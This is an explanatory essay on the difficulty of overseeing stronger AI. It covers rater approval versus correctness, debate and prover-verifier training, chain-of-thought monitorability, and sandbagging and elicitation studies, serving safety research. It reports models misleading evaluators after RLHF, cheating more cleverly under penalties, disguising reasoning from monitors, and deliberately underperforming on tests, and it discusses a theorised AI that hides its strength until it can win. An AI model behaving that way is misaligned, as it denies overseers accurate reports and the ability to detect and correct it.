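Suppose a model answers correctly a share *p* of the time, and a rater accepts a share *r* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong ones. The rater approves of

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

of everything the model writes. For a perfect judge, *r* is 1 and *w* is 0, so approval equals *p*. For a weaker judge, approval can move without *p*, or stay still when *p* rises. The numbers here are invented:

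| Model | Correct answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Trained only to be correct | 70% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| Trained only for approval | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The second model is much better than the first but scores slightly lower because its explanations convince fewer people. The third has learned only how to persuade.

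*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found something close to both patterns in models that answered questions and wrote programs. With an imperfect training reward, the models learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. The researchers then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, this reward did not depend on how well the models explained their answers, so evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and tended to mark the answers "unsure".

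The second result most closely matches the Lee games, because the models had improved at the task and the people judging them hardly noticed. The models are old, and developers have since changed their methods, but people probably haven't become better raters. The first problem has lasted too. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that current training still produces models that pursue high scores, sometimes by lying to people or manipulating them. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is his interpretation of recent incidents and experiments, not the result of a new trial with human raters.

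Raters can also badly overestimate a model. In early 2026 eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs of all ten, but only two survived expert review. A reader who trusted the models' tone would have accepted all ten. Experts also needed time to judge the proofs. After consulting specialists, OpenAI thought at least six of its own attempts were probably right, but other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those six.

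A more direct test of whether people can recognise a stronger model would be to show the same raters unlabelled answers from models of known strength. The tasks would be sorted by difficulty, so that researchers could look for the difficulty at which the ratings stop matching the correctness of the answers.

### Progress that users do not notice

Many users never give a model a task hard enough to show what it can do. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay on this problem by the journalist Garrison Lovely, appeared in TIME in January 2025 and disagreed with the many articles then declaring that AI progress had hit a wall. Lovely himself had written the previous June that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4. His summary in *Is AI hitting a wall or moving faster than ever* contrasts chatbots that could not count the Rs in "strawberry" with gains in technical fields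 that most people never saw. In about a year, models had gone from barely beating chance on PhD-level science questions to beating experts, and in months they had gone from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark.

The second figure was less reliable than it looked, though the direction was right. Bengio and colleagues put the leading FrontierMath score at about 10% at the beginning of 2025, and at 25% only that October. The figures may differ because different people ran the test in different ways.

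An ordinary user would miss a large improvement if the old model already handled most of their requests. Suppose the old model handles 95% of them and the new one handles 97.5%. Even a user who always recognised a good answer would have to try about 900 requests on each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. On harder problems, where the old model succeeds 10% of the time and the new one 50%, the same user would need only 17 problems per model. But hard problems are also harder to grade. A user who accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would approve 53% of the old model's answers and 65% of the new one's, and would need about 260 problems per model.

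Forecasters face a different problem, since they can't inspect a model that doesn't exist yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

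| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
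| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd partly attributes his own misses to misreading percentage scores. On a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. After seeing a score rise from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who keeps adding two points expects 12% four steps later, while one who keeps doubling expects 64%. Go commentators made a similar mistake when they treated a three-point lead as equally small in the opening and the endgame.

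These misses resemble Lee's prediction of a 5–0 win, which he based on an out-of-date version of AlphaGo. Most of the forecasters knew the current scores but misjudged how fast they would change. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. They may have done better because they had seen unreleased models, as Hassabis had seen AlphaGo's win probability on his phone, or because their optimism about their own products happened to bring their forecasts closer to the truth. Most people were right, however, to expect no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

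### Proofs that few people understand

In mathematics, people can now be certain that a model has done something extraordinary even if they cannot follow how. The clearest case is the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It is roughly the claim that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians proved it for two dimensions in 2019. РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, a Ukrainian news report, says that OpenAI's models finished a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026 and put it into Lean the next day.

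Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic or from something it has already checked. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first defines a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. Given *m* = *j* + *j* and *n* = *k* + *k*, the proof has to supply the number *j* + *k* and show that *m* + *n* equals (*j* + *k*) + (*j* + *k*). If the user supplies the wrong number, the kernel rejects the proof. The kernel checks a proof with a million steps in the same way, whether or not anyone understands the purpose of each step.

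The kernel cannot check that the theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about all waves with a certain property, but mistakenly defines the property so that no wave has it. The theorem is then true only because it applies to no waves, and Lean accepts it. So a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, but these are usually far shorter than the proof, and a mathematician can judge them without following the argument.

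There is a related mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which it released in September. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mismatch therefore does not diminish the models' achievement, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

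Lean also lets the public sort results that few people have time to read. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. Thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the three OpenAI has since withdrawn all came from the group without Lean proofs. The manuscripts cover 372 families of results, and the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family settles roughly one problem, the model succeeded about once in eleven attempts. Goldman thought novices should look for this kind of evidence, and here it includes the failures, which most track records omit. Like Master's 60 wins, though, it sets only a lower limit on the model's strength.

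The mathematicians who object most strongly to these releases don't dispute that the models can solve major problems. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real aim, understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which others would discuss and simplify over many years until they fitted into a textbook. The declaration warns that if machines produce true-or-false verdicts faster and faster, those verdicts may no longer come with new ideas.

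Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections will not hold up over time. He wrote that mathematicians already accept arguments that no individual can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because people wrote the classification and somebody understood each part of it at the time, whereas a new AI proof may start with no one understanding any of it. Nguyen's prediction depends on enough mathematicians wanting to do the interpreting. OpenAI has tried to encourage them. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company formed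 outside groups to explain some of its October results, and that their members will get the academic credit for what they write.

AI tools make it easy to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, worry about speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. For the 2027 conference, they therefore require every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the main ideas and difficulties, with the author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

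The conference now judges the theorem and the author's understanding separately. The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, since a determined author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and reviewers cannot question the author in a recording. Understanding would be harder to fake in ten minutes of live questions, but live interviews for well over a thousand submissions would take a great deal of reviewers' time.

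### Letting two models argue

Few tasks outside mathematics have a kernel that can check an answer. One proposal for the rest is to have a second model look for flaws in the first model's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two models, each trying only to win, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things.

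They explain the idea with Go. Only a player of about AlphaZero's strength can judge a move it recommends. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, and the two can play on to the end of the game, when a novice can see who has more points. They add that an amateur can estimate which of two professionals is better from a single game, though one result is weak evidence when the two are close in strength.

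A counting problem shows how much work the opponent saves the judge. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether a number is prime but has no time to test a million. Alice has to split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. If they add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests, so Alice's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

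Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory of computation. A judge who can only check a single submitted answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify once found. If two perfect players debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the apparently much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power puts partly random questions to a powerful prover it does not trust, also cover exactly PSPACE. Debate replaces the random questions with an opponent who has a reason to find weak spots in the argument.

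The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no errors. With people as judges, the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their only experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

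Recent trials with people have been less impressive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online to judge claims about little-known scientific developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. In the main condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which fits 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, whether right or wrong, and replied to the judge's questions. Accuracy there fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

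Debate clearly moved people toward the right answers, but they still did only slightly better than guessing. Guessing would give at least 53 right answers out of 92 about 9% of the time. With so few people, chance could also explain the 9-point gap between the two final scores. Combining several judges' answers by weighted vote gave the best result, 65.3%, while letting the judges talk to each other after the debate did not help.

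Consultancy matters because it is how most people use a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and that in earlier trials many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Asking follow-up questions gives little protection when the same model answers them.

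Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. It seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. When they instructed Sonnet to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version of debate, one model, the proposer, solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges the solution. They scored the judge on a 100-point scale that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones equally, and compared it with a judge that had heard only the proposer.

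| Debater | Judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Judge's gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

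The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict which pairs benefit, since the second pair has a wider gap than the first but gained nothing. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problem. The judge also has to check the critic's objection. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the judge checked much less for itself once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

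Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, so in the earlier formula *w* fell and *r* stayed about the same. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single statement takes less work than a full debate, but the experiment gives little support to Irving and colleagues' hopes for back-and-forth argument.

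### Training a model to be checkable

Developers can also train the model to give answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner and colleagues did this with primary-school mathematics problems and two language models of different sizes. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, was randomly assigned one of two roles. The "helpful" prover received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained again on solutions from both roles, with the sneaky ones included to teach it to reject plausible mistakes, and the cycle repeated.

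For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions looked so unlike human ones that people with limited time struggled to evaluate them. The helpful prover's solutions stayed easy to follow, but its accuracy ended up between that of the starting model and that of the correctness-only prover. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". A Go program that chose only moves a professional could follow would presumably lose some strength too.

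Although the people in the experiment were not involved in the training, they became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The first result suggests that a small model can stand in for a human judge. The second is more worrying because the same process produces a model that is increasingly good at fooling people, so anyone who uses this method has to be sure which prover is answering.

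It also depends on knowing the right answers, since the rewards come from comparing each solution with the correct one. That is easy for primary-school sums. But a weaker judge most needs help with questions that nobody can answer, and for those developers would need some other way to reward correct solutions.

### How oversight changes with the gap

All of these methods should get worse as the system becomes stronger relative to its judge, and Engels and colleagues measured how quickly in 2025. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, the study rated overseers and the stronger systems they oversaw on an Elo scale in four contests: Mafia (a party game in which players must find hidden traitors), debate, spotting a flaw planted in computer code, and a war game. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given rating gap, but in every contest that chance fell as the system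 being overseen grew stronger.

The study examined nested oversight, in which people supervise a slightly stronger system, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on. Each small step is safer than one large jump, but every step has to work. Suppose oversight across 100 points works 85% of the time. Four such steps cover 400 points, and the chance that all four work is 0.85⁴, or 52%. If one direct jump of 400 points worked 60% of the time, the chain would be the worse choice. The gap can also widen quickly, as it did for AlphaGo in the months after it played Lee.

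### Working that stays off the page

People judging language models have had an advantage that the commentators in Seoul lacked, because many recent models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering. A person or another model can read it for mistakes or signs of a bad plan. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make this checking possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

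One change is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A teacher who sees only the answer to a 40-minute problem can mark it right or wrong, but cannot see whether the student's method was sound or where the student made a mistake.

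OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, sees the same trend. When the company launched Astra, he said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). The company also said that Astra was more likely than its predecessors to disguise its reasoning, although it could not yet do so consistently on complicated problems. According to an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, described in the Russian business magazine Инк, being able to alter the written reasoning does not prove an intention to deceive. In some of the study's tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

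The study attributes the change partly to greater ability and partly to choices about design, training and cost. OpenAI had found earlier that a fairly small model writing long reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model writing little. The small model is easier to monitor, but for a company that handles millions of requests, the extra text costs money and makes users wait.

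## Can a model have abilities that its tests do not show?

Marking a model's answers or reading its reasoning reveals an ability only if the ability shows up there. AlphaGo's moves misled commentators, but its wins still showed its strength. When a strong player loses on purpose, the results are misleading too. Suppose a player who would normally win 91% of games against an opponent throws away 45% of those wins. The player then scores 50%, and a rating system rates the two as equal. A Go player who did this at a club would receive a larger handicap than they needed. In competitive sport this is called sandbagging, and AI researchers use the same word when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

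### Ability and performance

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, but a test records only what the system did under one set of conditions, which may not have been suitable. Philosophers often say that a person has an ability, such as swimming, if they would succeed when they tried. This also works for a language model if we can define "trying" without assuming that the model has intentions.

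By one definition, a model has a capability if there are some conditions, such as a certain prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it attempts the task. An answer counts as an attempt if the task explains it better than anything else does. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24 and answers 408. If it is multiplying, its answer should become 432 when the 17 becomes an 18, and stay at 408 when only the wording changes. A model that had copied 408 from earlier in the conversation would repeat it even when the numbers changed.

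On this account, a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Developers train chatbots to decline requests for things like phishing emails, but the right prompt can often get one anyway. The training made the model attempt the task less often but did little to change how well it does the task when it tries.

However, the check for whether a model is trying can miss a model that imitates a weaker one. Such a model also gives different answers when the numbers change, and it makes plausible mistakes, so to the tester it would look like a weak model doing its best.

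*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler definition, in which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself, such as a translation request that includes a French–English dictionary. The capability is hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know a prompt that works.

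By this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an untried prompt might reveal it. Suppose 1% of reasonable prompts would draw out a capability. A tester who tried 50 of them at random would miss it 61% of the time, and would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it. In practice nobody knows whether the share is 1%, one in a million or zero.

A success is better evidence about what a model can do than a failure is, though the model may have guessed, or seen the question and its answer during training. Once testers have ruled out both, a good score shows that the model can do at least that well, even if many other prompts failed.

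### Not asked, badly asked, or held back

Tests sometimes miss an ability because nobody thought to look for it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have drawn latent abilities out of models in many cases, sometimes long after release.

In other cases testers look for an ability but use a method that gets poor answers. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the methods. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it tools such as a command line, or have several copies criticise each other's work. They can also collect many answers and keep the best. The institute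 says that such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power for training.

Collecting many answers helps a lot if the tester can recognise a good one. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. The extra attempts help much less if nobody can tell which of the 20 answers is right.

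A test could also miss an ability if a company deliberately hid it from an auditor. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which hid the high emissions of its cars. Developers could make a model underperform by accident too, for example if they tried to remove a dangerous ability and only suppressed it.

A model may also hold back deliberately. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo had understated its strength by accident, but that an AI capable enough to notice that it wanted something different from its programmers would have a reason to deceive them about how smart it was. It would also have a reason to give no sign of trouble until it was nearly certain to win. He calls this incentive "convergent", meaning that systems with very different goals would share it.

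AlphaGo's play understated only the size of its lead. It never lost a game on purpose to look weak, and its engineers could always see its estimated chance of winning. A model with the motive Yudkowsky describes would have reason to falsify both its results and any estimate it gave of its own ability.

His argument concerns incentives, so it does not show that any existing model behaves this way. A model would need a goal that conflicts with its developers' goals, some way to recognise a test, and enough control to fail convincingly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) say that leading models already have many of the required abilities. Some behave differently when they are being tested, and some can adjust their performance to resemble that of a weaker system. It is much harder to test whether a model has a conflicting goal.

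### Recovering an ability that researchers have hidden

Researchers find it hard to study how well elicitation finds unknown abilities, because they don't know what they have missed. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by hiding abilities themselves. Their password-locked models did well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise performed like a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, and could measure how much they had recovered by comparing the results with the model's performance when given the password.

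They mostly used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The tasks included writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

| What the testers had | How much of the hidden ability they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good example of a long answer | Often most of it |
| A few hundred correct multiple-choice answers | Most of it |
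| Any number of examples from a weaker model | Often only part |
| No examples, but a way to mark programs or explanations of bugs | Most, if the model's visible performance was good enough to start with |
| No examples, but a way to mark mathematics answers, with a very weak start | Much less |

A single example can be enough to unlock the model because the locked model already has both the strong and the weak behaviour, and training only has to change which one it uses. Training on one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective at unlocking the others.

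The methods in the last two rows depend on the model's first attempts. In one, the model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers. If the model gets 20% right, about 128 answers are correct, so all 64 training examples can be correct. If it gets 1% right, only about six are correct, so most of the training examples are wrong. The method therefore has little to reward when a model almost never shows a hidden ability.

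When training improves a model, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example is good evidence that the ability was already there. Improvement after several hundred examples is weaker evidence, and the best check is to give the same training to a similar model that has no hidden ability.

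Hofstätter and colleagues compared fine-tuning, prompting and activation steering, which pushes a model towards some behaviour by changing its internal activations while it runs. They tried these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the full ability of both kinds, and steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind. Combining methods seemed to help, but they recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. Steering had worked better on Leela's forgotten chess puzzles.

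The locks in these experiments are artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained with a lock from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given the lock later. A naturally hidden ability might be even harder to reach, because the researchers had first trained most of their models to do the task well. The models were also small and from 2024.

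### Facts that a model does not state

An ability can be missing from a model's output even when nobody has hidden it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small language models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book. They collected about 1,000 answers to each question from each model and measured how well various scores separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

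One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The researchers' example had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability that the model would write an answer was higher for the right one in three of the eight pairs. When the researchers showed the model each answer and asked whether it was true, the probability of "True" was higher for the right one in five pairs. They also trained a linear probe, the kind of simple tool that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer was correct. The probe scored the right answer higher in all eight pairs.

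Across all questions, the probe scored 40% higher on average than the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma model but only 14% for Meta's Llama, partly because Llama did much better when asked whether an answer was true than when asked to produce one. A different question therefore brought out much of its knowledge without the probe.

On about 7% of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 tries, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. If a model gives an answer zero times in 1,000 tries, we can be 95% confident that its chance of giving it is below about 0.3% per try, so more sampling is a very inefficient way to find it.

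| Way of choosing an answer | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The model's answer when it always picks the likeliest next word | 21.2% |
| The most common of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| The probe's favourite among them | 23.7% |
| The probe's favourite, after the researchers add the correct answer to the list | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge choosing from the list without that addition | 44.3% |

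The models' lists often included a correct answer that the probe could not pick out. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these were lucky guesses. In other cases, the model never wrote the right answer, but the probe would have chosen it if it had been in the list.

This is like the Go experts who saw the point of AlphaGo's move 40 in Game 5 once it was on the board, although none of them had thought of it. Recognising an answer from a list takes less knowledge than producing it. The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, although this was the highest among the candidates. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions of the same four types, so part of its success may come from learning what correct answers of those types look like. They show that the models hold more information than they state, but not that any prompt would make the models state it, so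 by Greenblatt's definition knowing these facts may not count as a capability.

### Testers who do not know where to look

The researchers in the password experiments knew which models had a hidden ability, but the testers in a game that Taylor and colleagues organised did not. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could. The other three were decoys, and any of the five could have harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. The testers had to say which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

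The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying prompts and examining internal activity. They accused one of the two underperforming models and all three decoys, so they judged only one model in five correctly. An accusation was, if anything, weak evidence that a model was a decoy. With another 80 hours, and permission to train the models, they found the underperforming model they had missed, but they still judged only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

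Training was far better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct example from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. But the decoys sometimes improved too, perhaps because the example showed what kind of answer was wanted, so testers could not conclude from a higher score that a model had been holding back. Training on a different test was less reliable because a model could underperform on some tests and not others.

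The AI Security Institute's study summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, says training on the test itself may not be feasible for open-ended tasks, where a perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Outside testers also often lack permission to train a company's model. The institute argues that detection matters even if training restores the score, because a model that deliberately underperforms may be deceptive in other ways.

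Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rate because they ran only two games, one of them for practice, with ten models and one team of testers. The people who built the underperforming models were also trying to fool the testers. A model that decided for itself to hold back might be easier to catch, because it might have to reason about when to do so, or harder, because it might adapt to the testers' methods.

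### When a test can set an upper limit

A good score shows the minimum a model can do, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper limit on what it can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, sets out what would justify such a limit. The company chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into code each month. It then builds a similar task, gets the model to do it as well as it can, and uses the result to estimate how much harm the model could do in real use.

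When the concern is misuse, testers can stand in for the people who might misuse the model. If 100 skilled contractors work full time with the model and cannot make it do something dangerous, a lone attacker with the same access and less skill probably can't either. This conclusion holds only for the methods available at the time. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can repeat the test as methods improve and withdraw the model if necessary. Once people have downloaded the model, anyone with a copy can try to improve it, and no team of contractors can represent all of those people.

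If the worry is that the model is holding back, the company can either argue that sandbagging is unlikely or train the model in a way that would remove it. To support the argument, it could show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that its scores rise as steadily as earlier models' scores did, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood Research thought the models of the time could barely manage the necessary reasoning. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so a company today would have to test this again.

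The training option works only if the model also underperforms on the training examples, the training penalises this, and the penalty removes the underperformance. Each of these conditions can fail. Suppose a company has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test half, where the training may not affect it. If it holds back on three, all three are in the test half only 8% of the time. Holding back on more tasks makes the training more likely to penalise it, but holding back on only a few may leave a conspicuous gap in the model's scores.

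Training penalises underperformance only if someone can show or recognise a better performance. This is a serious problem for models better than people. If a Go program were hiding superhuman strength, training it on professionals' games would probably make it play like a professional, and the testers would conclude that this was its limit. Greenblatt and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. When they trained locked models on examples from a weaker model, the locked models often recovered only part of their ability. They point out that Anthropic had trained its Claude 3 models on examples from an earlier Claude to test for dangerous abilities, and that their own result weakens the conclusions from such tests.

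People and AI systems may work differently even when they are equally good at a task. Redwood Research notes that, in a set of AI research tasks, AI systems checked their score about eight times as often as people did. A model that learned to copy the human method might do worse than one that used its own method.

Rewarding the model for good results avoids the need for human examples, but the model still has to try the better method at least occasionally. Redwood Research suggests telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does. To use this approach for a move like AlphaGo's 37th in Game 2, the tester would first have to think of the strategy.

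### How much ability is going unused?

Some researchers think that current models have large abilities that nobody has drawn out. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it. Companies spend far more effort on building the next model than on studying the current one, and methods for using models keep improving. In three years, people will probably get more out of today's models than anyone can now. If so, a safety rule that applies when a model reaches a certain level of ability in tests could take effect too late.

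Sceptics accept that some ability goes unused but doubt that there is much of it or that the amount is growing. Developers now train models at length with rewards on tasks such as programming, and this training is itself a powerful way to draw out ability. When models fail at such tasks, the failures often look like poor reasoning that better instructions would not fix. A very detailed prompt can also get a good result because the person who wrote it did much of the thinking. Working for several months on better tools for a model has sometimes helped less than waiting for the next model.

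Both sides could be right about different tasks. Where developers can mark answers automatically, they can reward good ones millions of times, and there may be little hidden ability left to find. Running a small business is harder to mark and has received less of this training. When Anthropic had a Claude model run a shop, the model made many mistakes, and Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would have prevented many of them. Sceptics suggest using a model's performance on well-trained tasks to estimate what it could do on less-trained ones, but it is unclear how well ability transfers between them.

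Researchers could partly settle this by applying today's best methods to a model from 18 months ago. If the old model then performed nearly as well as a current one, much of the apparent progress would have come from better elicitation, and today's models probably have similar hidden abilities. If it improved only slightly, the sceptics would be right, at least about abilities that current methods can elicit.

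### What depends on the answer

Companies already rely on estimates of what their models cannot do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk of misalignment, where a model's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intend. Its argument starts with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to act against people's wishes without being noticed. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

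Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's data.

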